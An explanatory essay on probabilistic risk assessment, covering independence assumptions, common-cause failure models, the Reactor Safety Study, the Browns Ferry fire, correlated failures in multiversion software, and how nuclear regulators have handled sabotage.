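# Independence assumptions and base rates in estimating the probability of coordinated deliberate failures

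## How safety analysis builds a small probability from larger ones

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety analysis, is a method for estimating how likely an accident is when there are few or no past accidents to count. Analysts break the accident into smaller failures, find out how often each happens, and combine the results. The method grew up in the missile and nuclear industries, and nuclear regulators still rely on it. It can yield very small probabilities, mostly because an accident requires several safeguards to fail and analysts multiply their individual failure probabilities, each of which is already small. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and people who want to cause an accident can make them dependent. A coordinated deliberate failure occurs when one or more actors with a shared aim defeat several safeguards together.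 To estimate its probability, an analyst has to know how often people try and how often they succeed, and equipment records don't contain this information.

Probably nobody has ever flipped a fair coin fifty times and seen only heads, but we can calculate the chance by multiplying 0.5 by itself fifty times, which gives about one in 10^15. This example comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, which was produced by a team under the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen.

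An imaginary plant has a pressure vessel that overheats about once a year. It has four safeguards: an automatic shutdown, a backup cooling pump, a relief valve, and an operator who can flood the vessel by hand. A safeguard here means any component, procedure or person that is enough by itself to prevent the harm if it works, so the vessel bursts only if all four fail. Suppose each fails one time in a hundred when needed.

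### Event trees

An event tree begins with one thing going wrong, called the initiating event, and follows the possible courses from there. If a vessel overheats, the tree first forks at the automatic shutdown, which works 99 times in a hundred and ends the sequence. On the branch where it fails, the tree forks again at the pump, then at the relief valve, then at the operator. One overheating in a hundred gets past the shutdown, one in 10,000 gets past the pump as well, one in a million past the valve, and one in 100 million past all four. At one overheating a year, the probability that all four fail is 10^-8 a year.

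Trees for real plants have more branches, because the other systems may still be needed when one works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrated the method with a large pipe break in a reactor and four systems that affect what follows: electric power, emergency core cooling, radioactivity removal and containment. Each system can either work or fail, which gives sixteen paths. But the other three systems cannot operate without power, so a path on which the power fails and the emergency cooling works is impossible. Removing such paths cuts the tree by about half. It also changes the calculation, because the loss of power counts once, at its own fairly large probability, whereas a careless analyst would have multiplied four small probabilities. Rasmussen's team gave a system a separate failure probability at each place it appeared in the tree, because its chance of failing can depend on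 what has already happened on that path.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Every fork in an event tree needs a probability, but whole systems often fail too rarely to provide a useful record. Analysts can address this with a fault tree. They start with the system's failure and trace its possible causes back, step by step, until they reach parts that fail often enough to provide a useful record.

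Two kinds of gate connect the levels. At an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough, and the analyst can add their probabilities as long as they are small. At an AND gate, all the inputs have to occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. In the Commission's example, a reactor's safety systems lose their electricity if either the alternating current or the direct current fails, because alternating current drives the equipment and direct current runs the controls that switch it on. If each fails with probability 0.001, the chance of losing power is 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so an AND gate connects those two failures.

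*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces fault trees to Bell Labs, which created them in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme and explained them with a household water heater. The tank ruptures if the relief valve fails to lift and the burner stays on. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor fails, the controller fails, or the gas valve fails to close. Three pairs of failures can therefore rupture the tank, each made up of the relief valve and one other part. Each pair is a minimal cut set, a set of failures that are together enough to cause the accident and none of which can be left out. Losing the relief valve, the sensor and the controller would also rupture the tank, but that set is not minimal, because the relief valve and the sensor are enough. The probability of the accident is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets.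 If every part fails independently with probability 0.01, the sum is 3 × 10^-4, and the relief valve is the obvious part to improve because it belongs to all three pairs.

For the plant with four safeguards, a tree that stops at the level of whole safeguards has one minimal cut set, which contains all four. Suppose an analyst extends the tree and finds that the shutdown, the pump, the motor that opens the relief valve and the operator's gauges all draw on one electrical panel. The panel fails with probability 0.001, and each safeguard has a further 0.009 probability of failing through faults of its own. Each safeguard still fails about one time in a hundred, but the tree now has a second minimal cut set, with the panel as its only member, and the probability of losing all four safeguards is about 0.001. This is a hundred thousand times the earlier answer, solely because the analysis is more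 detailed. Rasmussen's team analyzed systems in great detail, and a typical tree in their study had some 300 basic causes, 1,000 gates and 30,000 combinations of failures that would disable the system.

### Independence and conditional probability

The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, that is, if P(B | A) = P(B). For four failures, the rule that holds whether or not they are independent is

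P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C).

If the four safeguards are independent, every factor is 0.01 and the product is 10^-8. If instead each of the other three fails half the time once the shutdown has failed, regardless of what the remaining two do, the product is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 × 10^-3. This is one in 800, which is 125,000 times the probability under independence.

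The two plants can look identical when each safeguard is tested separately. In both, the pump, the valve and the other two safeguards may each fail once in a hundred demands, so an inspector who tested them individually for years would record the same four numbers at either plant. Those numbers are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 0.01, which is the value for a plant where the four only ever fail together. Independence therefore needs separate evidence.

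In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety advisers, put the chance that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail at about one in a thousand demands. He allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect repeated in every relay. A defect of that sort had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. General Electric put the probability of the accident in question at 2.4 × 10^-15, or about one in 400 trillion. Wellock records that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (then the regulator), thought this "nonsense", and that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000. No reactor could run long enough to show a frequency as low as General Electric's, so the company's figure could only have come from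 a calculation.

### Accident, shared cause and intent

If the shutdown relay sticks from wear and the pump's bearing happens to seize in the same hour, those are independent failures. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail from one shared cause that nobody intended. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that break down because both were maintained incorrectly. In a coordinated deliberate failure, a technician and the operator on duty might agree to destroy the plant. The technician would disable the shutdown, the pump and the relief valve on the same night, and the operator would leave the vessel to overheat.

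Bad maintenance damages only the components that received it, but a technician who wants the whole system to fail will seek out the others. Separate power supplies and different manufacturers give considerable protection against accidents with a shared cause, but they may only give a saboteur more tasks to complete.

In any year somebody either attempts this or does not, so the probability of losing all four safeguards splits into two terms:

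P(all fail) = P(no attempt) × P(all fail | no attempt) + P(attempt) × P(all fail | attempt).

This follows from the rules of probability and doesn't assume independence. The difficulty is in estimating the inputs. If attempts come at a rate of 10^-4 a year, or one per 10,000 years of operating such a plant, and each succeeds with probability 0.3, the second term is 3 × 10^-5. If the safeguards are independent against accidents, the first term is very close to 10^-8. The deliberate term is then about 3,000 times the accidental one and makes up nearly all of the total.

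The attempt rate and the success probability are invented, but even if attempts were a hundred times rarer and success ten times less likely, the deliberate term would be 3 × 10^-8, still three times the accidental one. With the success probability left at 0.3, the two terms would be equal only if attempts were as rare as one in 30 million years, and it is hard to think what evidence could support that figure. Similarly, in the coin example, if one coin in a million has two heads, the chance of fifty heads in a row is about one in a million, and the calculation for fair coins hardly affects the result.

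Sabotage accounts for a larger share of the total when the calculated probability of accidental failure is lower. A fifth safeguard as reliable as the others would cut the accidental term to 10^-10 but barely change the total, unless it also hindered the saboteurs. In the plant where the last three safeguards each fail half the time once the first has failed, the accidental term is 1.25 × 10^-3, and the same saboteurs add only about 2 per cent to it.

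### The Reactor Safety Study

Before 1975, nobody had carried a calculation of this kind through for a whole nuclear plant. Until then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for quantifying the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes that point in the history, which it published in 2025. Earlier estimates varied widely. Wellock describes two from the mid-1960s, one of which put the frequency of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while the other ranged from 10^-8 down to 10^-16 a year.

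Rasmussen's team of 60 people began in 1972 and spent three years and about four million dollars studying two reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom. They used event trees to find the sequences that could melt the core and fault trees to estimate most of the probabilities. For Surry, they began with about 130,000 conceivable sequences and removed those that made no physical sense, then those too improbable to matter compared with others that had similar radioactive releases, which left 78. In 51 of these, no more than one safety system had to fail after the initiating event, so the result did not depend on multiplying many small probabilities together.

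The calculated rate was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) gives it as 5 × 10^-5, down slightly from 6 × 10^-5 in the 1974 draft. The figure excludes sabotage, and reviewers later judged that the team had understated its uncertainty. The people who commissioned the work had expected to confirm the customary figure of one in a million, and were surprised when the first thorough calculation gave a rate fifty times higher. Small leaks, human error and common causes were among the main contributors.

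### What so low a frequency claims

One melt in 20,000 reactor-years is an average rate, so a melt could happen next year. The rate holds only while the plant, its surroundings and the way people run it stay as the analysts assumed, so it does not describe the distant future of any one plant. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt is one in 200 each year. If nothing changed for forty years, the chance of at least one melt among them would be about 18 per cent.

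When the estimate was published, there was too little operating experience to test it well. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, and at the estimated rate the expected number of melts in that time was 0.01. Even if the true rate had been twenty times higher, the chance of seeing no melts would have been about four in five.

A very low estimate of frequency is also correct only if the routes to failure that nobody has thought of are very rare. An estimate of 10^-8 a year for the burst vessel means that all the routes to a burst, including those missing from the tree, together produce less than about one burst in a hundred million years. Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove their list of accidents complete, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed one large enough to change the overall risk much. An omission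 matters less for an estimate of 5 × 10^-5 than for one of 10^-8, because an overlooked route with a frequency of one in a million a year would add 2 per cent to the first figure and multiply the second by about a hundred.

In the debate over failed reactor shutdowns, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff adopted an informal goal of 10^-6 a year for a major accident and 10^-7 for any single way of reaching one. Wellock calls these goals "unverifiable" because it would take generations of operating experience to establish them. In 1980 the government's reactor safety advisers proposed a goal of 10^-4 per reactor-year for a large-scale fuel melt, with a separate limit on how often a melt should lead to a large release. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they split the target because they thought it hard to show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than 10^-4, given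 that sabotage, earthquakes and other events could make several things fail at once.

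## Failures that share an accidental cause

On 22 March 1975, seven months after Rasmussen's team released its draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many of the systems that could have cooled one of its reactors. *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to all operating plants twelve days later, attributes the fire to a candle. Workers had run new cables through the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. They plugged the gap with a temporary seal and held a candle flame to it to check for air leaks. The seal was highly combustible and caught fire, and slightly higher air pressure in the spreading room pushed the fire through the wall. The workers fought the fire where it had started, apparently without realising that it was spreading behind the wall.

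In the cable spreading room the damage extended only a few feet. On the other side of the wall, the fire burned control cables for both Unit 1 and Unit 2, and pumps that lost their controls were unusable even if they were intact. The operators cooled Unit 1 by lowering the pressure through relief valves and feeding in water with the pumps they still had. They were in some danger themselves. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a control room operator who took a call from firefighters reporting that the roof of the cable spreading room was collapsing, and who realized after hanging up that this roof was the control room floor.

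The safeguards at Browns Ferry shared a location. Safeguards can also share a design, as the defective relays in the West German reactor did, or a maintenance crew, as the two badly maintained pumps did. Others share an environment, such as the river that supplies their cooling water or the coast they stand on. In 2011, one tsunami knocked out the emergency power of several reactors at Fukushima.

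### Adding the cause to the tree

An analyst who knows of a shared cause, such as the electrical panel that served four safeguards, can add it to the fault tree as its own event and then estimate the probability of the other failures given that it has happened. Rasmussen's team did this for the Browns Ferry fire. Its draft had considered electrical fires without quantifying them. The team had judged that a fire near the cable spreading area was fairly unlikely, that firefighting would limit it, and that the separation between cables would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity. After the fire, the Environmental Protection Agency called for a thorough examination of such failures, and the team calculated how likely the fire had been to melt the core.

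Nearly all of the risk came from a period when the controls of the relief valves had failed or could have failed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the calculation with the final study, a melt in that period required four efforts to fail within about two hours:

- restoring a steam-driven cooling pump (probability of failure 0.4)
- repairing a standby system that could inject liquid into the reactor (0.4)
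- opening a bypass to increase the flow from the control rod pump (0.3)
- keeping at least one relief valve working, or repairing one (0.06)

The product is 0.003, or about one in 300. American reactors had experienced one such fire in about 200 reactor-years of operation. From this, the team estimated the frequency of a melt caused by fire at 10^-5 per reactor-year, about a fifth of its estimate for all other causes.

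The team still multiplied the four probabilities as if the repairs were independent. It assumed that enough staff were present to work on several repairs at once, but smoke or a wrong diagnosis could have slowed all of them. When the team lengthened the typical repair times for three of the four by half, the frequency rose to 5 × 10^-5, as high as the estimate for all other causes together. Shortening them by the same factor gave 2 × 10^-6.

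This method works only for causes that somebody has identified. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, remarked that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. Hanauer, who had called General Electric's figure nonsense, chaired their review group. Modern software has the same limit. Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe a program that builds fault trees for aerospace and other industries. The analyst declares each common cause, such as debris from a burst engine striking several parts of an aircraft. The program treats all other faults as independent, so a shared cause that the analyst overlooks adds nothing to the result.

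A cruder check, which requires no list of causes, is to assume that a doubtful safeguard always fails and see how much the answer changes. Rasmussen's team put the frequency of the worst accidents at about 10^-9 per reactor-year. For accidents that begin with a small pipe break, this was roughly the product of the frequency of the break (10^-3) and the probabilities of a safety system failing (10^-2), a particular kind of containment failure (10^-1), unfavourable weather (10^-1) and a large population downwind (10^-2). If the safety system always failed, the answer would rise only a hundredfold. The weather and the size of the nearby population don't depend on whether the safety system works, so for accidents it is safe to multiply by their probabilities.

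### The beta-factor model

Shared causes are too varied to list completely, so analysts also estimate how often failures share a cause, whatever it is. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which engineers apply to redundant trains (parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job).

Suppose a plant has two identical trains, and each fails with probability q when needed. A fraction β of each train's failures comes from causes that disable both trains, and the remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from faults of its own. A shared cause then strikes with probability βq, and each train fails by itself with probability (1 − β)q. Both trains are lost if the shared cause strikes or if both happen to fail separately. The separate failures are independent of each other by construction, so the analyst can multiply them:

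P = ((1 − β)q)^2 + βq.

The formula ignores the tiny chance that the shared cause and two separate failures all occur on the same demand. With q = 10^-3 and β = 0.05, the first term is 9 × 10^-7 and the second is 5 × 10^-5, so the probability that both trains fail is about 5 × 10^-5, compared with 10^-6 if the failures were independent. Shared causes account for 5 per cent of each train's failures, but for 98 per cent of the cases in which both fail. If one train has failed, the chance that the other has also failed is about 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under independence.

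The shared term exceeds the independent one once β is larger than about q. For trains that fail once in a thousand demands, this happens when more than about one failure in a thousand is shared. Halving q while β stays the same then halves the chance of losing both trains, whereas under independence it would cut that chance to a quarter. For the plant with four safeguards that each fail once in a hundred demands, a β of 0.05 gives a probability of about 5 × 10^-4 for losing all four, which is 50,000 times the 10^-8 calculated by assuming independence.

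### Three or more trains

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every train, which is a weakness when there are more than two. Real causes often disable two trains and leave the third working. Under the model, adding a third train would leave the probability of total failure at 5 × 10^-5, so the money spent on it would bring almost no benefit.

The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a parameter for each further train. With three trains, β is the fraction of a train's failures that at least one other train shares, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures that extend to all three. The probabilities are then:

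- (1 − β)q that a particular train fails alone
- ½β(1 − γ)q that a particular pair fails together
- βγq that all three fail together

The factor of one half appears because each train belongs to two pairs. If β is 0.05 and γ is, say, 0.5, a single cause disables all three trains with probability 2.5 × 10^-5, and all other ways of losing the three add less than 10^-7. Adding the third train therefore halves the risk. If the plant instead needs two of the three trains working, losing any two is enough for an accident, and the probability of that is about 6.5 × 10^-5. The beta-factor model gives 5.3 × 10^-5 because it leaves out causes that disable exactly two trains. The simpler model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on how many trains the plant needs. A fourth train would require another parameter, δ, for the fraction of triple failures that extend to the fourth.

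The alpha-factor model describes the same possibilities by counting events. Analysts collect the failures that have occurred in groups of m similar components and sort them by how many components each event disabled. If n_k events disabled exactly k components, then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_m).

Suppose that of 100 recorded failure events in pairs of pumps, 99 disabled one pump and one disabled both. Then α_2, the fraction of events that disabled both pumps, is 0.01. The corresponding β is about 0.02, because β is a fraction of failed pumps, and two of the 101 failed pumps were in the shared event. This conversion assumes that the crew tests both pumps together, and staggered tests require a different one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that alpha factors are so widely used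 partly because they are easy to calculate directly from event data. American nuclear analysts rely mainly on the alpha factor model and the multiple-Greek-letter model.

### What the American data contain

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the American database of common-cause failures for the NRC. According to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, its staff find the events by searching failure databases and the reports that plant operators file after incidents. They record how many components each event disabled, and they use a mapping method to adapt evidence from groups of one size to groups of another. They then combine the counts for a particular kind of component with a prior, a starting estimate drawn from a wider pool of equipment. The more events there are for that kind of component, the less the prior matters.

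The most recent estimates cover 2006 to 2020. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α_2 of 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. If the crew tests the pumps together, β is about 0.021. With q at 10^-3, the chance that neither pump starts is then about 2.2 × 10^-5, which is 22 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

The proportion depends on the cause, and is 0.0152 for failures due to design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment. It also depends on the equipment. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) gives separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. The priors for strainers are two to three times higher than the general prior, which is plausible, since the same debris can clog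 every strainer on a river. Ma and colleagues recommend the new priors over the general one. The new priors lower the final estimates for pumps and generators by between 10 and 70 per cent, so the figure of 0.0107, which is based on the general prior, may be somewhat high.

The data are becoming scarcer. The table shows how many common-cause events Ma and colleagues count in each period, and how many were complete, meaning the whole group failed.

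| Period | All events | Complete events | All events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 25 | 32.8 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 23 | 21.2 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 14 | 15.6 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 2 | 3.3 |

As shared failures become rarer, the estimates depend more on the prior. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) includes an extreme case. Only five American pressurised-water reactors have more than one turbine-driven pump for auxiliary feedwater. In fifteen years these pumps had no common-cause failure and at most one failure of any other kind, so the published values depend almost entirely on the prior. The first version of the estimates had also included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure of two is impossible. The laboratory planned an update for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025. Because the alpha factors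 are proportions, they fall only if shared failures decline faster than single ones.

### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers can protect redundant computers against a shared physical fault by housing them separately, giving each its own power supply and shielding them from their surroundings. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that hardware protected in this way fails independently. They don't consider that assumption reasonable for software, where failures come from mistakes in human reasoning. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so a second copy offers no protection against them. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voting mechanism compares the outputs.

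A system that takes a majority vote of three versions fails when at least two of them are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, this happens with probability 3p^2 − 2p^3. Butler and Finelli take p to be 10^-6, which gives about 3 × 10^-12 per run, or about 10^-8 per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together with any probability from zero to about 10^-2 per hour, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible amount of testing could determine the actual probability when failure rates are this low.

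An experiment is feasible at much higher failure rates, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported one in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass an acceptance test. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

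Their test of independence began with each program's own failure rate. If program i fails on a fraction p_i of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P_0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_27).

The chance P_1 that exactly one program fails follows in the same way, and two or more fail with probability 1 − P_0 − P_1. Multiplying this by a million gives the expected number of coincident failures. In a hypothetical case where every program failed on one input in a thousand, independence would imply about 345 inputs on which at least two failed, with a standard deviation of about 19. A count of 500 would be very hard to attribute to chance. Knight and Leveson's count was so far above the prediction for their programs that they rejected independence with high confidence, although most of the programs were very reliable individually. Some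 programmers had made quite different mistakes that happened to produce wrong answers on the same inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected, among them Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles. They argued that a student exercise was not a fair trial, and that stricter control of the specification, the testing and the contact between teams would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent and had never claimed that several versions are useless. Their reply seems right. A stricter process might well reduce the number of coincident failures, but the experiment shows that keeping the teams apart does not guarantee independence. A student exercise cannot establish how strongly the programs of experienced professionals would fail together.

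### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They imagined a large population of programs that teams might write from a given specification. Some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, their programs are independent draws, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)^2. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, and the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)^2 over all inputs:

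P(both fail) = E[θ^2] = (E[θ])^2 + Var(θ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. The term (E[θ])^2 is the product we would get by assuming independence. The variance cannot be negative, so the true probability is at least as high as this product, and equals it only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that two programs each fail on one hard input in ten and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures were independent, the probability of both programs failing on the same input would be 10^-6, but it is actually 0.01 × 0.1^2, or 10^-4, which is a hundred times higher. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing too. This can happen even when the teams that wrote the programs are fully separated.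 Similar reasoning may apply to AI models, whose errors can also be correlated.

The model also applies to pumps if x stands for the conditions on the day. A fire in the cable spreading room, for example, corresponds to an input that many programs fail on. The beta-factor model is the special case in which an event makes every train fail on a fraction βq of days, and each train fails with probability (1 − β)q on all other days.

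Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They asked what happens if the developers force the teams to use different methods, for instance different algorithms or programming languages. The two methods, A and B, then have separate difficulty functions, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

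The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the hard 1 per cent of inputs for method A doesn't overlap with the hard 1 per cent for method B, the programs never fail together.

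That condition is demanding. Suppose that a tenth of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. The chance of a double failure is then 10^-5, ten times the product of the individual failure probabilities. The overlap would have to be as small as one hard input in a hundred to match independence. Even so, forced diversity usually helps. If two programs written by method A fail together as often as two written by method B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either. In the example, with an overlap of a tenth, a mixed pair is still ten times less likely to fail together than two programs written by the same method. Developers seldom know the difficulty functions well enough to predict the overlap.

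### When somebody chooses the cause

The American database sorts failures into causes such as wear, design errors, fire and debris. The human causes are accidental actions, poor maintenance, faulty procedures and failure to follow a correct procedure. The database has no category for deliberate damage, and the published parameters estimate how often unintended causes have disabled several components.

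In the Eckhardt-Lee model, x is drawn at random, so hard inputs matter only in proportion to how often they come up. An attacker who can choose x will choose a hard one. In the example, both programs fail with probability 10^-4 on a random input and 10^-2 on a deliberately chosen hard input. If the attacker can study the programs beforehand and look for an input on which both fail, the probability could be close to one.

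Forced diversity may also protect less well against an attacker, who may be able to arrange a separate condition for each safeguard, such as a flood for one and a power cut for the other. Rasmussen's team could safely multiply the probabilities of bad weather and a large nearby population, which together reduced the frequency of the worst accidents by a factor of a thousand. A saboteur, however, can choose a plant near many people and wait for bad weather.

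If a technician has just deliberately disabled one train and has access to the other, the probability that the second will be disabled too, which corresponds to β, could be anything up to one. Records of worn bearings and clogged strainers can't be used to estimate it.

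## How safety analysis treats sabotage

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its risk calculations. Eight reviewers of the 1974 draft, including a study group of the American Physical Society, pressed the team to evaluate how vulnerable reactors were and what a saboteur could do to them. The team replied that nobody had a comprehensive method for estimating the probability of sabotage against any target, nuclear or otherwise. It claimed instead that the worst sabotage would be no more severe than the worst accident in the study, and that successful sabotage could be expected to do only a small fraction of that damage.

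A ceiling on the consequences does not limit the risk, because risk also depends on frequency. If saboteurs caused a release as large as the worst accidents once in a million reactor-years, such releases would be a thousand times more frequent than the study's figure of 10^-9, even though none would be worse than the accidents it described. The team had just said it could not estimate the probability of sabotage, yet it also wrote that successful sabotage appeared unlikely under the security measures of the time and that nuclear plants seemed far less susceptible than most other industrial targets.

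### The safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally excluded sabotage from its safety goals. The first version, issued in 1983, set a goal of keeping the chance of a large-scale core melt below one in 10,000 per year of operation. A plant could meet this goal however vulnerable it was to sabotage. The Commission left sabotage out because it saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". It also said it intended to keep the risk at its "present, very low, level", although without a measure it could not know that the level was very low. The final statement, issued in 1986, also excluded sabotage.

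The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seems to have kept sabotage outside the goals in its 1986 policy statement. In 2000, NRC staff recommended possible changes to the policy. In a paper on updating it, staff wrote that the goals apply to reactor accidents and do not address sabotage. The NRC's 2025 history still presents the 1986 statement as the final policy.

### The Limerick case

In 1989 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to exclude sabotage from its environmental review of a reactor 25 miles from Philadelphia. Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, had challenged the reactor's licence. It argued that ignoring sabotage broke American environmental law, which requires agencies to consider the significant environmental effects of their decisions. The owner's risk assessment covered fires and earthquakes but not deliberate acts. The NRC's staff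 wrote that an analysis of sabotage was "beyond the state of the art of probabilistic risk assessment", and judged that the additional risk from sabotage lay within the uncertainties of the accident estimates.

The second statement requires at least a rough estimate of the risk, which the first implies nobody has. The second is also less reassuring than it sounds. The NRC's 1984 *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* put the usual uncertainty in core-melt frequency at about a factor of ten above and below the best estimate for causes inside the plant, and at a factor of 10 to 30 for external causes. If the best estimate is 5 × 10^-5 and the upper end is ten times higher, sabotage could cause nine times as many core melts as all accidents together, and the total would still lie within the uncertainty.

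The NRC's appeal board defended the staff. It knew of no principles for predicting sabotage the way one predicts the next high tide, and it noted that every plant needed a security plan in any case. Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists counted at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981 and argued that a risk assessment was therefore possible, but the boards found his evidence insufficient.

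Becker (1989), writing for the majority, upheld the NRC because courts defer heavily to an agency's scientific judgements in its own field and because the citizens' group had proposed no workable method for assessing the risk. Becker contrasted the case with an earlier dispute over Three Mile Island, where the NRC had claimed that it could not quantify psychological stress. Its licensing board rejected that claim after the opponents produced convincing evidence against it and the staff conceded that responsible organisations were already doing some quantification. On sabotage, the court held only that the group had failed to cast serious doubt on the NRC's position, and it did not find that sabotage was improbable.

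Judge Anthony Scirica dissented from Becker's opinion on this point. Agencies may ignore effects that are remote and highly speculative, but the NRC had never found that sabotage fit that description. Scirica objected that the agency had treated "meaningful" as meaning "quantifiable". The NRC itself had suggested in a proposed 1983 policy that experts judge poorly documented causes of accidents, including sabotage, in numbers or in words. Scirica would have sent the case back for the agency to devise a method or justify why it could not. The majority feared a proceeding without any standards, which is a reasonable concern about litigation. Scirica has the better argument on the substance, because leaving a risk out of a total has the same effect as estimating it at zero.

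### An assumed attacker

Security regulators lack a probability of attack, so they assume that an attack takes place. They define a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, equipment, training and any help from insiders. The NRC publishes the general outline and restricts access to the details.

Reactor safety used to work in much the same way. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulators before the Reactor Safety Study chose certain hypothetical accidents, made conservative assumptions about them, and required plants to withstand the result. Probabilistic methods later supplemented this approach for accidents, but security analysts still rely on it.

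Choosing a design basis threat does not involve estimating how often such attackers will come. They may never come, or stronger ones may. Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues at Pacific Northwest Laboratory wanted to know how often sabotage would melt a reactor core. In *A Ranking of Sabotage/Tampering Avoidance Technology Alternatives* (1986), they decided against using design basis threats because these contained no information about frequency.

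### Fault trees without probabilities

Once analysts have assumed an attacker, fault trees can still help them identify which equipment the attacker would have to reach. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues found that the methods used by Rasmussen's team could reveal the structure of accident sequences even where the data were inadequate. They advised analysts in such cases to state the limits of knowledge and to feel no pressure to quantify the unquantifiable, except by giving bounds.

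Vital area analysis adapts a plant's fault tree to sabotage. The analyst removes the probabilities and replaces each failure with the location from which somebody could cause it, so each minimal cut set becomes a set of locations.

The imaginary plant with four safeguards and a shared electrical panel might have the shutdown and the pump in room A, the relief valve in room B, the operator's controls in room C, and the panel in room D. To disable all four safeguards, an attacker would have to reach either D alone or all of A, B and C. These are the two minimal cut sets. If the plant protects D and any one of the other three rooms, the attacker cannot complete either set. Protecting A, B and C without D would cost more and still let an attacker disable all four safeguards from D.

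The analyst multiplies no probabilities here, so the result does not depend on an independence assumption, but the tree must be complete. If nobody had noticed that the four safeguards share a panel, the analysis would have produced only the set A, B and C, and the plant might have put all its guards in front of one of those rooms.

When analyzing sabotage, analysts also cannot discard a combination of failures just because it would be rare as an accident. Rasmussen's team dropped the most improbable sequences, which makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can cause three failures on the same night that would coincide by chance only once in a million years.

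### Interruption and neutralisation

Analysts then estimate how well the protection works. Guards interrupt an attack if they reach the attackers before the attackers have finished, and they neutralise it if they then stop them. The effectiveness of the protection is

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation),

where the second factor is the probability that the guards win, given that they arrive in time. Both factors assume that somebody is attacking.

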